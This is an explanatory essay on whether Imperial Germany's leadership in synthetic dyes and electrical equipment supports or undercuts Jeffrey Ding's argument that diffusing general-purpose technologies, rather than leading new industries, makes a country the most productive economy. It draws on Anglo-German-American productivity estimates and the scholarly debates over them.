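# Imperial Germany's science-based industries in Jeffrey Ding's argument about innovation and diffusion

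## What Germany led in before 1914, and how productive its economy was

Between unification in 1871 and the First World War, Germany became the world's main producer of synthetic dyes and one of the leading makers and exporters of electrical equipment. These industries were science-based, meaning that their products came out of organised scientific research. They were part of the Second Industrial Revolution, a group of advances in steel, chemicals, electricity, engines and machine tools that historians usually date from 1870 to 1914. But just before the war the average German worker still produced about a quarter less than the average British worker, while the United States had overtaken Britain.

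Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses this record in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that nations gain economic leadership by spreading certain technologies widely through their economies, and that leading in new industries is not enough. Germany matters to the argument because it at first looks like the strongest counterexample.

The other side focuses on leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries whose pioneer country, on this view, earns monopoly profits and rises to economic leadership. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding gave British cotton textiles and German chemicals as standard examples. His own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses across most of the economy and prompt complementary inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Diffusion is the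 spread of a technology among its possible users, as distinct from its invention or first sale. One body of science can give rise to both a leading sector and a general-purpose technology. In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), Ding treats the firms that made electrical equipment as a candidate leading sector, and electrification, the adoption of electric power by everyone else, as a candidate general-purpose technology.

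### Dyes and electrical equipment

The synthetic dye industry began in Britain. In the 1850s William Henry Perkin, a teenage chemist trying to synthesise quinine, accidentally discovered a purple dye, mauve, and went into business near London. German firms soon took over the market from British firms, as Zwirn recounts in *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008).

German dye companies employed chemists to turn university research into commercial products. The raw material was coal tar, a by-product of making gas and coke. University chemists worked out what a natural dye consisted of and how it might be built from simpler compounds. A company's salaried chemists then looked for a way to make it from cheap materials that would work reliably at factory scale. Indigo, the most important natural dye, took longest. Adolf von Baeyer synthesised it in 1880, but his method cost too much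 to compete with indigo from plants, and BASF, the dye company at Ludwigshafen, brought a synthetic version to market only in 1897. BASF and its rival Hoechst were ready to spend nearly £1 million on the research. By 1912 indigo made up about a quarter of the 96,000 tons of coal-tar dyes that Germany exported.

Research on this scale needed many chemists. Hoechst employed one university-trained chemist for every 25 or 30 workmen, and German chemical firms set aside part of each year's profit for research as routinely as they did money for interest. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (2020), cites a count of 25,000 science and technology students in German universities in 1910, compared with 3,000 in British ones. He thinks the German universities' responsiveness may have been a key factor in the dye firms'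 success.

In 1913 German firms made about 140,000 tons of dyestuffs, over 85 percent of world output. Other figures differ, partly because they measure different things. Some estimates of Germany's share of production are nearer 80 percent, while some accounts give 90 percent, which fits its share of world trade in dyes better. Germany's share was lower by value. According to a wartime document of the US Senate Finance Committee, Germany supplied 74 percent of the $92 million worth of artificial dyes that the world consumed in 1913, and over half of the materials that other countries needed to make the rest.

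Germany had about half of world exports of electrical equipment. A few very large combines dominated the industry, chiefly AEG in Berlin, which had a capital of 155 million marks and branches around the world, and the Siemens companies, whose founder Werner von Siemens had helped to develop the dynamo. German electrical exports were worth $69 million in 1913, compared with roughly $48 million (203 million marks) for dye exports in 1912.

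These were big shares of fairly small markets. In 1907, the whole chemical industry, including dyes, employed 188,000 of Germany's 5.76 million manufacturing workers, or a little over 3 percent, according to *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (Broadberry and Burhop, 2007). An industry of that size can supply most of the world's dyes without raising the average output of German workers much, so market shares are a poor guide to how productive the economy was.

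### Britain, Germany and the United States compared

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machinery, or because they and their employers use what they have to better effect. Total factor productivity is an attempt to isolate the latter: it is the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. Economists find it by subtraction:

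growth of output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + growth of total factor productivity

Crafts estimates that German output per hour grew by 1.75 percent a year between 1871 and 1913. More capital per hour accounts for 0.63 percentage points of that, and total factor productivity for the other 1.12. British output per hour grew by 1.06 percent a year between 1873 and 1913, with 0.38 points from capital and 0.68 from total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is the growth left over after subtracting capital's contribution, so it includes the effects of better techniques, better-educated workers and moves from one kind of work to another, as well as any errors in the other two figures.

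The table sets Britain (strictly, the United Kingdom) at 100 for each date. The German figures for GDP per head come from Crafts, and the American one for 1872 is an estimate by Angus Maddison, who reconstructed national accounts for much of the world. The whole-economy labour productivity figures, which Ding also uses, come from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry.

| Britain = 100 | Date | Germany | United States |
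|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 1871 (US: 1872) | 56 | 78 |
| GDP per head | 1913 | 74 | over 100 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | about 1871 | 59.5 | 89.8 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | about 1911 | 75.5 | 117.7 |
| Output per worker, manufacturing | 1875–84 | 92–101 | – |
| Output per worker, manufacturing | 1907 | 105–128 | over 200 |

The United States overtook Britain in labour productivity during the 1890s or 1900s and was decisively ahead in GDP per head from about 1900. Germany narrowed the gap with Britain but did not close it in the economy as a whole. It did not gain on the United States. Dividing the German figures by the American ones puts German output per worker at 66 percent of the American level around 1871 and 64 percent around 1911.

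Germany's economy overtook Britain's in total size, going from about three-quarters as large in 1871 to 14 percent larger in 1913. Over the same period, the American economy went from 1.2 to 3.4 times the size of Britain's. Total size matters for how many battleships a state can pay for, but Ding is asking about sustained economic efficiency. On that measure, Germany was catching up with Britain, which was itself losing the lead.

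The American lead over Britain is less certain in total factor productivity. Ding acknowledges that Britain may have stayed ahead on that measure until the war. In the figures he uses, the United States was at a little over 90 percent of the British level around 1910 and nearly 10 percent above it by 1920. Crafts, using other estimates, puts the United States ahead by 1911 in every sector except services. Neither ordering is secure, because estimates of capital stocks for this period are unreliable. Germany still trailed Britain on this measure, and Crafts attributes almost all of the gap in output per worker that remained between the two countries in 1910 to Germany's lower total factor productivity.

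### How far ahead was German manufacturing?

Unlike the rest of the German economy, manufacturing was at least as productive as its British counterpart by 1907, though economic historians disagree about whether it was well ahead. Broadberry and Burhop find rough equality throughout the period. Albrecht Ritschl of the London School of Economics, in *The Anglo-German Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935* (2008), finds a German lead of 20 to 28 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from the two available methods of comparing productivity.

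A direct benchmark compares physical output per worker in a single year, using industries that made the same product in Germany and Britain. In cotton spinning around 1907, a German worker produced 2,295 kilograms of yarn a year and a British worker 2,630, so German productivity was 87 percent of the British level. Broadberry and Burhop made such comparisons for industries that employed about 29 percent of German manufacturing workers, let each industry stand for its wider branch, and averaged the branches, weighting them by employment. They put German manufacturing productivity at 105 percent of the British level. The method's weak points are the matching of products and workers, and the large part of manufacturing for which no match exists.

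A projection starts instead from a benchmark for a later, better-documented year and works backwards, using each country's own record of how output and employment changed. In 1936, German output per worker was about 102 percent of the British level. On one set of figures, German output per worker in 1907 had been 68.4 percent of its 1936 level, and British output per worker 62.0 percent. The ratio for 1907 is then 102 × 68.4 ÷ 62.0, or 112.5 percent. The calculation uses no data on relative levels in 1907, so any error in the growth rates affects the result. If a historian overstates German growth after 1907, the estimate of the German level in 1907 will be too low.

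Ritschl thinks the standard index of German industrial output, which Walther Hoffmann published in 1965, overstates growth in metal processing, a huge category that covers machinery, electrical goods, vehicles and ships. The index has no direct output figures for this category. Hoffmann inferred output from wage bills, assuming that wages always took the same share of the industry's income. But German workers gained bargaining power after 1918 and their share rose, so his method mistakes higher wages for higher output. Hoffmann estimated that metal processing grew by 70 percent between 1913 and 1929, while Ritschl, using sales records, estimates about 20 percent.

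Broadberry and Burhop's projection put Germany about 50 percent ahead of Britain in 1907 when they used an earlier version of Ritschl's series. They found this implausible given their benchmark of 105 and kept Hoffmann's index. Ritschl repeated the calculation and got a lead of 31 percent, which fell to 26 percent when he added the military aircraft production that officials had hidden in the construction figures of the 1936 census.

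He also rebuilt the 1907 benchmark. Corrections to individual industries and dates raised it from 105 to 112. The German industry surveys counted everyone in a plant under its main product, so a coal company's steelworkers could count as miners. He replaced those numbers with a workplace census that recorded what each person made, which raised the figure to 120. He then left out firms of five people or fewer, because the British census had skipped many small workshops, and this raised it to 128.

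Broadberry and Burhop (2008), in *Resolving The Anglo-German Industrial Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935*, accepted little of this. Their surveys recorded output and workers for the same firms, and taking the number of workers from a different source breaks that link. For motor vehicles, the census counts 146 firms with six or more employees, while the survey counts 69. The surveys had also left out most small firms, so in their view the final step corrects a mismatch that did not exist. They revised four industries, which moved their estimate from 105 to 108.4. They conceded more on the projection, adopting Ritschl's series for the branches of metal processing but weighting them differently, which gave the 112.5 calculated above. They agreed that Hoffmann had overstated the growth of output, but argued that he had also overstated the growth of employment, so the two errors partly cancel.

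Broadberry and Burhop also cite a 1905 British government enquiry, which found that German wages in a range of building, engineering and printing trades averaged 83 percent of British ones. They doubt that workers paid so much less could have produced so much more. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the enquiry's list has no chemical workers or steelworkers, and output per worker can be high relative to wages where employers have installed more machinery. Crafts credits capital with 19 points of Germany's 22-point productivity lead over Britain in industry (a wider category than manufacturing) in 1910. Broadberry and Burhop's point about cotton is harder to answer. Ritschl's revisions raise German cotton productivity from 86 to 128, and it is difficult to see how British mills could have paid higher wages, been that much less productive, and still dominated export markets, including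 Germany's.

By the end of the exchange, one side's estimate was 108 to 113 and the other's was 120 to 128. Germany probably had a modest lead, but its size is unsettled.

The American starting point is also disputed. Maddison's figure of 78 for American GDP per head in 1872 (Britain = 100) is a projection. Marianne Ward and John Devereux built a direct benchmark for the same year and put the United States 18 percent ahead of Britain, which would mean that it had already overtaken Britain before the period in question. Broadberry and Burhop side with Maddison because most of the benchmarks for later years fall within 10 percent of the projected series. On either estimate, the United States was ahead in 1913.

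The German shortfall also does not depend on the dispute over manufacturing. Broadberry (2004), in *Explaining Anglo-German productivity differences in services since 1870*, notes that Ritschl's alternative series make pre-war German industry look stronger and German farming weaker, with little effect on the total. Both sets of estimates put Germany ahead of Britain in chemicals (114 or 131, with Britain = 100) and in metals and engineering (139 or 152), but well behind in food, drink and tobacco (67 or 73). American manufacturing workers produced more than twice as much as British ones in 1907, so even Ritschl's highest figure leaves German manufacturing at less than two-thirds of the American level.

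## The leading-sector view and Ding's reply

Many political scientists who study the rise and fall of great powers treat Germany's chemical industry as a model of how a country gets ahead. Their argument, the leading-sector view, applies the product cycle to nations. In the product cycle, a firm that launches a new product has no competitors at first and can charge well above cost. Rivals then learn to copy the product, the price falls and the extra profit disappears. Similarly, a country that pioneers a new industry gains most while the industry is young and growing fastest, and its lead lasts until other countries learn the techniques or a new group of industries emerges.

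Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), took up the observation that major innovations "tend to cluster in time and space", which would help explain why one country can lead in several new industries at once. He later added that an economy well suited to one era's technology is likely to be poorly suited to the next era's, so the old leader tends to miss its chance. George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), made the sharpest claim about monopoly, writing that one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth". Thompson had earlier matched the output of leading sectors to the growth rates of the leading economies, and he blamed Britain's decline on slow growth in steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and motor vehicles.

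Daniel Drezner's *State Structure, Technological Leadership and the Maintenance of Hegemony* (2001) and Espen Moe's *Governance, Growth and Global Leadership* (2007) apply the argument to Germany. Both trace the success of its chemical firms to research and schooling. German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research, and in 1890 Germany had twice as many academic chemists as Britain. Drezner also thinks the benefits reached well beyond dyes, since industries related to chemistry accounted for 40 percent of the industrial research laboratories that opened between 1899 and 1946.

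Parts of the leading-sector view are compatible with Germany's productivity record. Moe calls chemicals an important reason why Germany was industrially "Europe's number one power" by the First World War, and Germany did lead Europe in total industrial output. Its share of world industrial production rose from 13 to 16 percent between 1870 and 1913, while Britain's fell from 32 to 15 percent. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to explain, because Ding asks which economy became the most efficient. Modelski and Thompson's argument also doesn't require Germany to come first. On the list of major innovations they use for 1850 to 1914, American firms introduced 45 percent and German firms 18 percent, which would make the United States the expected leader.

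Ding argues that the leading-sector view is wrong about how a new technology makes a country richer. On that view, the gains come early, go to the country that invents the technology, and are concentrated in a few new industries. Ding expects them to come decades later, go to the country that adopts the technology most widely, and be spread across many industries. He considers four possible general-purpose technologies for the period: electrification, the internal combustion engine, chemicalization (the spread of chemical processes into industries such as food, glass, metals and oil refining) and interchangeable manufacture (making identical parts with specialised machine tools). He argues that only interchangeable manufacture had spread far enough before 1914 to help the United States overtake Britain.

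### When the gains came

Factory electrification shows how slow the process could be. In the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove most factories through shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors often put one large motor where the steam engine had stood, and they still had to turn all the shafting even when few machines were running. Around the 1890s, new factories began to give each group of machines its own motor, which wasted less power. The big gain came when every machine had its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and extend a plant without rehanging the shafts. But unit drive needed machine tools that suited electric motors and cheap power from large utilities, and it did not become widespread until the 1920s.

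Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 55 percent in 1919. Crafts, whose estimates Ding uses, credits electricity with 0.56 percentage points of annual growth in American GDP per head between 1899 and 1929. From 1919 to 1929 it contributed 0.98 points a year, almost half of all growth.

Chemicalization was slow too. Industrial chemists had long studied each product separately, so someone who knew how to make a dye knew little that would help an oil refiner. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to teach chemical processes as sequences of basic steps that many industries shared, such as condensing and crystallising. These steps became known as unit operations, and chemical engineers who learned them could use that skill in more than one industry.

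Ding also points out that German chemical production grew faster between 1935 and 1951 (2.6 times) than between 1895 and 1913 (2.4 times), although a leading sector should grow fastest when it is young. This evidence is weaker, because output grew only 1.5 times from 1913 to 1935, which looks more like the slowdown that the product cycle implies, and because two world wars and a depression distort the whole series. The output of chemical firms is also a poor measure of how far other industries had adopted chemical methods.

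Interchangeable manufacture had a head start on electricity and chemicals. The turret lathe dates from 1845 and the universal milling machine, which cuts metal into complex shapes, from 1861. A specialised machine tool repeats one operation so exactly that workers can assemble the parts with little hand-fitting. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg showed that makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars adopted improved metal-cutting methods one after another between 1880 and 1910. These industries all cut and shaped metal, so a solution to one industry's problem was useful to the next. The number of American workers in trades that might use machine tools grew from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. This timeline is a much better fit than that of electricity or chemicals for the date when the United States overtook Britain.

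A sceptic might ask whether Ding chose machine tools because the date fitted. In a 2025 roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues), Drezner found it persuasive about the past, despite his own earlier work on leading sectors, but objected that the theory is useful only in hindsight if nobody can tell beforehand which technologies are general-purpose. Ding can answer that he took his candidates from earlier scholarship and that machine tools were decades older than the others, so he had a reason to expect their effects first. The classification is still open to dispute. Richard Lipsey and colleagues, economists who have tried to list the general-purpose technologies in history, rate machine tools only as a near miss because their use was largely confined to manufacturing.

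Steel is the leading sector that is hardest for Ding to dismiss, because it grew at the right time for the leading-sector view. Germany and the United States both passed Britain in steel production by the early 1890s, and by 1914 Germany made more than Britain, France and Russia combined. Ding replies that tonnage is misleading. British firms had moved into open-hearth steel, which was better and more expensive, and in 1890 they made about four times as much of it as German firms did. Germany made cheap steel by the Thomas process and sold much of it abroad at dumping prices, some of it to British firms that improved and re-exported it. Historians who have compared the two industries find little difference in productivity. Ding's export figures for 1922 are weak evidence, because Germany had lost the steelworks of Lorraine by then. But the trade data for 1899 and 1913 also show that Britain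 had the stronger comparative advantage in iron and steel.

### Inventing and adopting

If monopolizing innovation made a country rich, some country should have had a monopoly. Ding took the list of innovations in which American firms had a large share and counted only those in the four leading sectors. The American share fell to about a fifth.

| First introduced in, 1850–1914 | Chemicals | Electricity | Motor vehicles | Steel | Total |
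|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Britain | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Several countries | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Twenty-nine innovations is a small sample, and the list gives a minor improvement in one field the same weight as a transformative one in another. Still, it shows little evidence of an American monopoly, and Germany leads.

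The countries differed much more in how widely they used the inventions. Germany, the United States, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. By 1912, on Ding's calculation, Britain was producing about half as much electricity per head as Germany and a fifth as much as the United States. American output per head was therefore about two and a half times Germany's, even though Germany had around half of the world's exports of electrical equipment.

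This contrast between selling a technology and using it cannot explain much of the productivity gap before the war. Ding himself argues that electricity had little effect on productivity until after 1914. Germany also produced twice as much electricity per head as Britain and was still less productive. At best, the comparison is a sign that Americans were generally quicker to put new technologies to use, even though the productivity gains from electricity came later.

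His evidence on machinery bears more directly on the pre-war years. In 1907 American industry used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British or German industry (the German figure is for 1909). British machine tools were of higher quality than American ones throughout the period, and German ones were better in some fields, so Ding does not attribute the gap to better American machines. British engineers who toured American workshops in the 1850s were struck by how many trades used special machines for single operations.

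Horsepower is a rough measure of interchangeable manufacture, because it includes pumps and rolling mills as well as lathes. The first count of machine tools dates from 1930, when German manufacturing had 10 percent fewer per employee than American manufacturing. The gap was far wider for some of the tools that mattered most for mass production, at 80 percent for broaching machines, which cut a shape in one pass, and 29 percent for gear-cutters. These figures suggest that Germany's shortage was more in particular kinds of machine tool than in the overall number, though by 1930 German firms had been copying American methods for decades.

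### How widely growth spread

The small size of the German chemical industry matters because, as a rough rule, an industry's direct contribution to national productivity growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth. Take an illustrative economy, with invented numbers, in which a new industry makes up 2 percent of output and its productivity grows by 8 percent a year, while productivity everywhere else grows by 1 percent:

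new industry: 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 percentage points a year

everything else: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 percentage points a year

If the new industry doubled its growth rate to 16 percent a year, national growth would rise by another 0.16 percentage points. It would rise by more, about 0.20 points, if the rest of the economy grew at 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

Ding told ECIPE that a leading sector is called that because it becomes its country's largest industry. German chemicals never came close to that before 1914. A defender of the leading-sector view would have to argue that the industry contributed mainly by helping other industries, which the example leaves out. Ding cannot dismiss this argument, because he needs it too. American machine-tool makers produced only about $31.5 million of goods in 1914, less than Germany earned from exporting dyes. If they mattered, it was because of what their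 customers made with the machines. Ding replies to Drezner's point about research laboratories that most of the effect probably came after 1914.

Ding cites *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer 2019) for the finding that the "great inventions" accounted for 29 percent of the growth of American total factor productivity between 1899 and 1909. The economist Robert Gordon's term covers electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and modern communications. The 2017 working-paper version estimates their contribution at about 0.3 percentage points a year, which agrees with the 29 percent if total growth was about 1 percent a year. From 1899 to 1941, their share was just under 40 percent. Much of the rest came from large, unglamorous industries such as construction, farming and food.

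So most of the growth came from outside the new industries, as Ding expects. But Bakker and colleagues do not think one technology was behind it. They tested whether electricity had raised productivity indirectly across the economy and rejected this as the main cause. They credit the American innovation system as a whole, especially how easily efficient firms displaced inefficient ones. Ding can fairly reply that they tested electricity, while his explanation for the pre-war years is machine tools. But nobody in this exchange has measured how much machine tools contributed.

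Ding accepts that growth could be widespread for unrelated reasons, and looks for a direct link. The toolmaker Brown and Sharpe had sold its universal milling machine to 31 other toolmakers and 27 other firms by 1867, including makers of ammunition and jewellery. The share of American lathe patents for general-purpose designs rose from a third in 1816–65 to 60 percent in 1900–21. This is good evidence that the same tools were useful to many trades, but those trades may not have been a big enough part of the economy. Industries that used the new machinery were a minority of manufacturing, and manufacturing produced less than a quarter of national income. Ding adds railways, steamships and the mechanical reaper, which extend the link to transport and farming but not to most services.

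### Engineers, societies and standards

Ding argues that some countries adopt a general-purpose technology more widely than others because of their skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply it. He thinks the United States needed large numbers of competent mechanical engineers more than it needed outstanding scientists, of whom it had fewer than Germany or Britain.

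The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to fund colleges of agriculture and the mechanical arts. The United States had six engineering schools that year and 126 by 1917. German technical colleges leaned more towards theory. Professional societies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, spread knowledge among American firms and promoted common standards for parts like screw threads. A single firm has little reason to pay for a standard that benefits its whole industry. Germany's main engineering association put safety standards first, and the German machine industry had no national movement for common parts until after the First World War began.

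In chemicals, too, American universities were the first to make engineering a separate discipline. German firms kept chemists and mechanical engineers apart, and German universities did not treat chemical engineering as a separate subject until after the Second World War. But most of this evidence concerns the years after 1914, and the British case complicates the argument. Between the wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States but used them less effectively, which Ding attributes to weak links between British colleges and industry.

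That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, want Ding to say in advance which arrangements work, instead of inferring it from who succeeded. He replies that the arrangements serve the same function across eras but take different forms, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees.

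Ding also gives no figure for engineering students in Germany. He reports that the United States had 14,130 in 1906, about ten times as many as Britain. Crafts counts 25,000 science and technology students at German universities in 1910, which does not suggest a country short of technical training. The categories differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which country had more engineers. Ding's case against Germany therefore has to rest on what students learned and how well colleges and firms worked together, which are much harder to measure than enrolment.

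### How good a test is Germany?

Ding discusses Germany within his American case study and does not give it one of its own. He says that a good theory should explain why the United States did better than Germany at turning the same technologies into productivity. The comparison is useful because both countries had access to the same inventions at the same time. Germany was stronger in science, but the United States was better at adoption and became more productive. However, the two countries differed in many other ways, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the effects of those differences.

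Ding compares the two theories in three historical cases: Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution, the American case, and Japan's challenge to the United States. Only Japan failed to become the new leader. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, so on the leading-sector view Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s. Ding argues that American firms spread computers through more of the economy, helped by a broader supply of people with computing skills. Wei and Solingen consider this strong support for his theory. David Kang, another contributor to the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, thinks Japan's population was always too small and that its governments were unwilling to make the reforms its economy needed. Ding replies that he measures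 economic power by efficiency as well as size. This addresses Kang's point about population but not his point about reform.

Ding's claim that no country monopolised chemical innovation creates a difficulty for his use of the German case. If Germany never had a monopoly, the leading-sector view did not imply that it would become the most productive economy, so its failure to do so is not evidence against the view. Ding's best reply is to distinguish inventing from selling. German firms made most of the world's dyes, regardless of who invented them. If that counts as dominance, Germany met the view's condition and still did not become the most productive economy. If only dominance of innovation counts, the theory survives, but its proponents will have to give up one of their favourite examples.

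Scholars have offered many other reasons for Britain's decline and the rise of Germany and the United States, from immigration to natural resources and labour relations, and Ding does not try to sort through them all. It therefore remains possible that dyes and electrical equipment strongly boosted the German economy but something else offset the effect. Ding can answer that these industries were too small to have boosted it much, at least directly, and the arithmetic supports this. To rule the possibility out, he would need to know how much each industry added to German growth, but the industry-by-industry figures in his case study are for the United States.

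## How economic historians explain Germany's gap with the United States

Around 1911 the average German worker produced about 64 percent as much as the average American. Economic historians have tried to explain the gap by the number of Germans who still worked on farms, by America's high wages and large market, and by how German factories acquired and used American machinery. Several of these explanations could be partly right, but they affect Ding's argument differently. If most of the gap came from farming, for example, the spread of machine tools would explain little of it.

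### Farms, factories and services

A country's average output per worker depends on which jobs people do as well as on how productive they are in them. Take two imaginary countries that have only farms and factories. In both, a factory worker produces 100 units a year and a farm worker produces 50. Farms employ 10 percent of workers in the first country and 35 percent in the second:

first country: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 50 = 95

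second country: 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 50 = 82.5

Output per worker is 13 percent lower in the second country, although its factories and farms are just as productive. To catch up without moving anyone out of farming, it would have to raise output per factory worker by 19 percent.

Broadberry (1998) argues in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* that this effect was large in practice. He attributes the American and German gains on Britain between 1870 and 1990 mostly to workers leaving farming and to better services, and much less to manufacturing. The table uses the sector figures in Broadberry (2001), *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990*, and its comparisons with the United States come from dividing his German figures by his American ones.

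| | German output per worker, 1911 (Britain = 100) | German output per worker, about 1870 (US = 100) | German output per worker, about 1910 (US = 100) | Share of jobs, Germany 1913 | Share of jobs, Britain 1911 | Share of jobs, US 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 67.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 34.5% | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| Industry | 122.0 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 37.9% | 44.1% | 31.8% |
| Services | 81.3 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 27.6% | 44.1% | 36.2% |
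| Whole economy | 75.5 | 66.3 | 64.1 | | | |

The explanation works well for Germany and Britain. Britain let in foreign food freely and had few farm workers left, while Germany taxed imported wheat and still had a third of its workers on the land. Suppose Germany had had Britain's mix of jobs, with output per worker in each sector unchanged. Weighting the sectors by their shares of British jobs gives:

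0.118 × 67.3 + 0.441 × 122.0 + 0.441 × 81.3 = 97.6

Germany would have been almost level with Britain. The same calculation with the American mix of jobs, and with Germany's position relative to the United States, gives a very different result:

0.320 × 65.2 + 0.318 × 63.0 + 0.362 × 75.8 = 68.3

That is only about four points above the actual figure. Both calculations are rough, because the weights should be shares of output and farm workers produce less than others. Better weights would not remove the contrast, however. The United States had nearly as large a share of its workers on farms as Germany did, and it was ahead in every sector.

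Farming may also have held Germany back indirectly. Broadberry thinks that German shops, banks and other services were less productive than British ones partly because they were scattered across a rural society. In London, thousands of commercial firms worked close together, so each could specialise. This again explains Germany's gap with Britain better than its gap with the United States, which had productive services despite a large farm population. Broadberry credits the American gains in services to large, centrally managed organisations that used new office and communications technology, starting with the railways. In his account, the gains came from adopting new methods widely, as Ding would expect, but machine tools contributed at most indirectly.

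The mix of jobs helps explain why Germany failed to gain on the United States. Between about 1870 and 1910, German industry rose from 56 to 63 percent of the American level, and farming and services roughly held their positions. Germany still slipped by two points overall, partly because the share of Americans working on farms fell from 50 to 32 percent, somewhat faster than in Germany. However, a two-point change is well within the likely error of such estimates.

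The gap with the United States was therefore widest in industry, where the American lead was old. Broadberry and Irwin, in *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century*, find that American industry was already well ahead of British industry by 1840. The turret lathe and the universal milling machine did not yet exist, so they cannot have created the lead, although they may have extended it. American output per worker in industry was 54 percent above the British level around 1870 and 94 percent above it around 1910. By 1990 the lead was back to 63 percent, so Broadberry's point that manufacturing mattered little fits the whole period better than it fits the decades that concern Ding.

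### High wages and a large market

Other historians point to conditions that made machinery more profitable in America. Erwin Rothbarth (1946), in *Causes of the Superior Efficiency of U.S.A. Industry*, and John Habakkuk (1962), in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century*, both argued that people who could get their own farm would not work in a factory for low pay. American manufacturers had to pay high wages, so they had a strong reason to buy labour-saving machines. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 a year to own and run, and does the work of two people. It is worth buying if each worker earns $600 a year, but not if each earns $400.

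Market size matters because a specialised machine saves wages only if there are enough orders for the same part to keep it busy. Richard Nelson and Gavin Wright (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership*, traced American strength in mass production to the world's largest home market and to abundant raw materials. Wright had earlier found that American manufactured exports relied unusually heavily on non-renewable resources, and increasingly so between 1880 and 1920.

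Rothbarth and Habakkuk compared the United States with Britain, but similar causes may have operated in Germany. Veenstra and de Jong (2015), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, estimate that output per worker in German manufacturing was about 56 percent of the American level in 1909 and about 50 percent in the mid-1930s. They conjecture that low wages and varied demand kept German productivity down.

Despite giants such as AEG, German industry around 1906 had the smallest plants and firms of the countries that Kinghorn and Nye (1996) compared. Veenstra and de Jong at first found no direct link between average plant size and productivity across American states in 1909, and concluded that small plants were not necessarily a handicap. The published version of *A Tale of Two Tails* (2016) reports a positive link. It estimates that moving German workers into larger plants, on the American pattern, would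 have narrowed the gap by about a quarter, leaving three-quarters of it. This estimate calls for caution because the finding changed between versions and because states with larger plants may have been more productive for other reasons.

Broadberry's estimates suggest that capital explains little of the gap in output per worker between German and American industry. Around 1910, German output per worker was 63 percent of the American level, and total factor productivity, which allows for capital, was 68 percent. This gives little support to the argument that high wages led Americans to use more machinery, because the extra capital should then account for much of their higher output. In *Manufacturing and the Convergence Hypothesis* (Broadberry, 1993), he had already argued that capital per worker could not by itself explain the gap between Europe and America, and he related the gap to the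 choice of technology. But Ding's figures show that American industry used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as German industry. Perhaps American firms put more of their capital into powered machinery and less into buildings, or the estimates of capital are wrong.

High wages and a large market are an alternative to Ding's explanation of why machinery spread further in America, but they are consistent with his claim that it did so and raised productivity there. If German manufacturers bought fewer specialised machines because labour was cheap and orders were small, training more mechanical engineers might have made little difference.

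### Did German firms adopt American machines?

German toolmakers were studying and copying American machines long before 1914, so they do not fit well into a familiar account of the gap. In that account, Americans built specialised machines for mass production while Europeans kept to general-purpose machines and skilled craftsmen. Some versions add that Europe became trapped in its less productive approach.

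Richter and Streb (2011), in *Catching-Up and Falling Behind*, follow one firm, J. E. Reinecker of Chemnitz. Reinecker made machine parts until 1873, when its founder bought an American grinding machine at the Vienna World's Fair and copied it. By 1915 the firm had bought more than 100 machine tools from 21 American makers, usually only one of each type. Its engineers took each machine apart, drew every component and made replicas until they could build a working copy. The founder's son went to the United States in 1882 and worked in factories there. The firm also began to design its own machines, and by 1900 it had applied for 37 German patents, five of which it also filed in the United States.

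To see whether other firms followed the same path, Richter and Streb counted patents that their owners kept for at least ten years. The German patent office charged a renewal fee that rose every year, so owners who kept paying probably thought their inventions valuable. German machine-tool firms obtained an average of 2.4 such patents a year up to 1899 and 7.3 a year from 1900 to 1914. Richter and Streb conclude that copying taught German firms to innovate. The First World War then cut them off from foreign machines, and many returned to copying in the early 1920s. From 1926 to 1932 they obtained 31.1 long-lived patents a year.

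German officials may have helped by delaying American patents. Between 1900 and 1914, American toolmakers waited an average of 2.2 years for a German patent, compared with 1.3 years for firms in Chemnitz. Richter and Streb also found that 55 firms that American officials and toolmakers listed as notorious copiers held more long-lived patents per firm than other German toolmakers. This fits their argument, but the list dates from the 1920s, and Americans may have been more likely to notice firms that were already strong.

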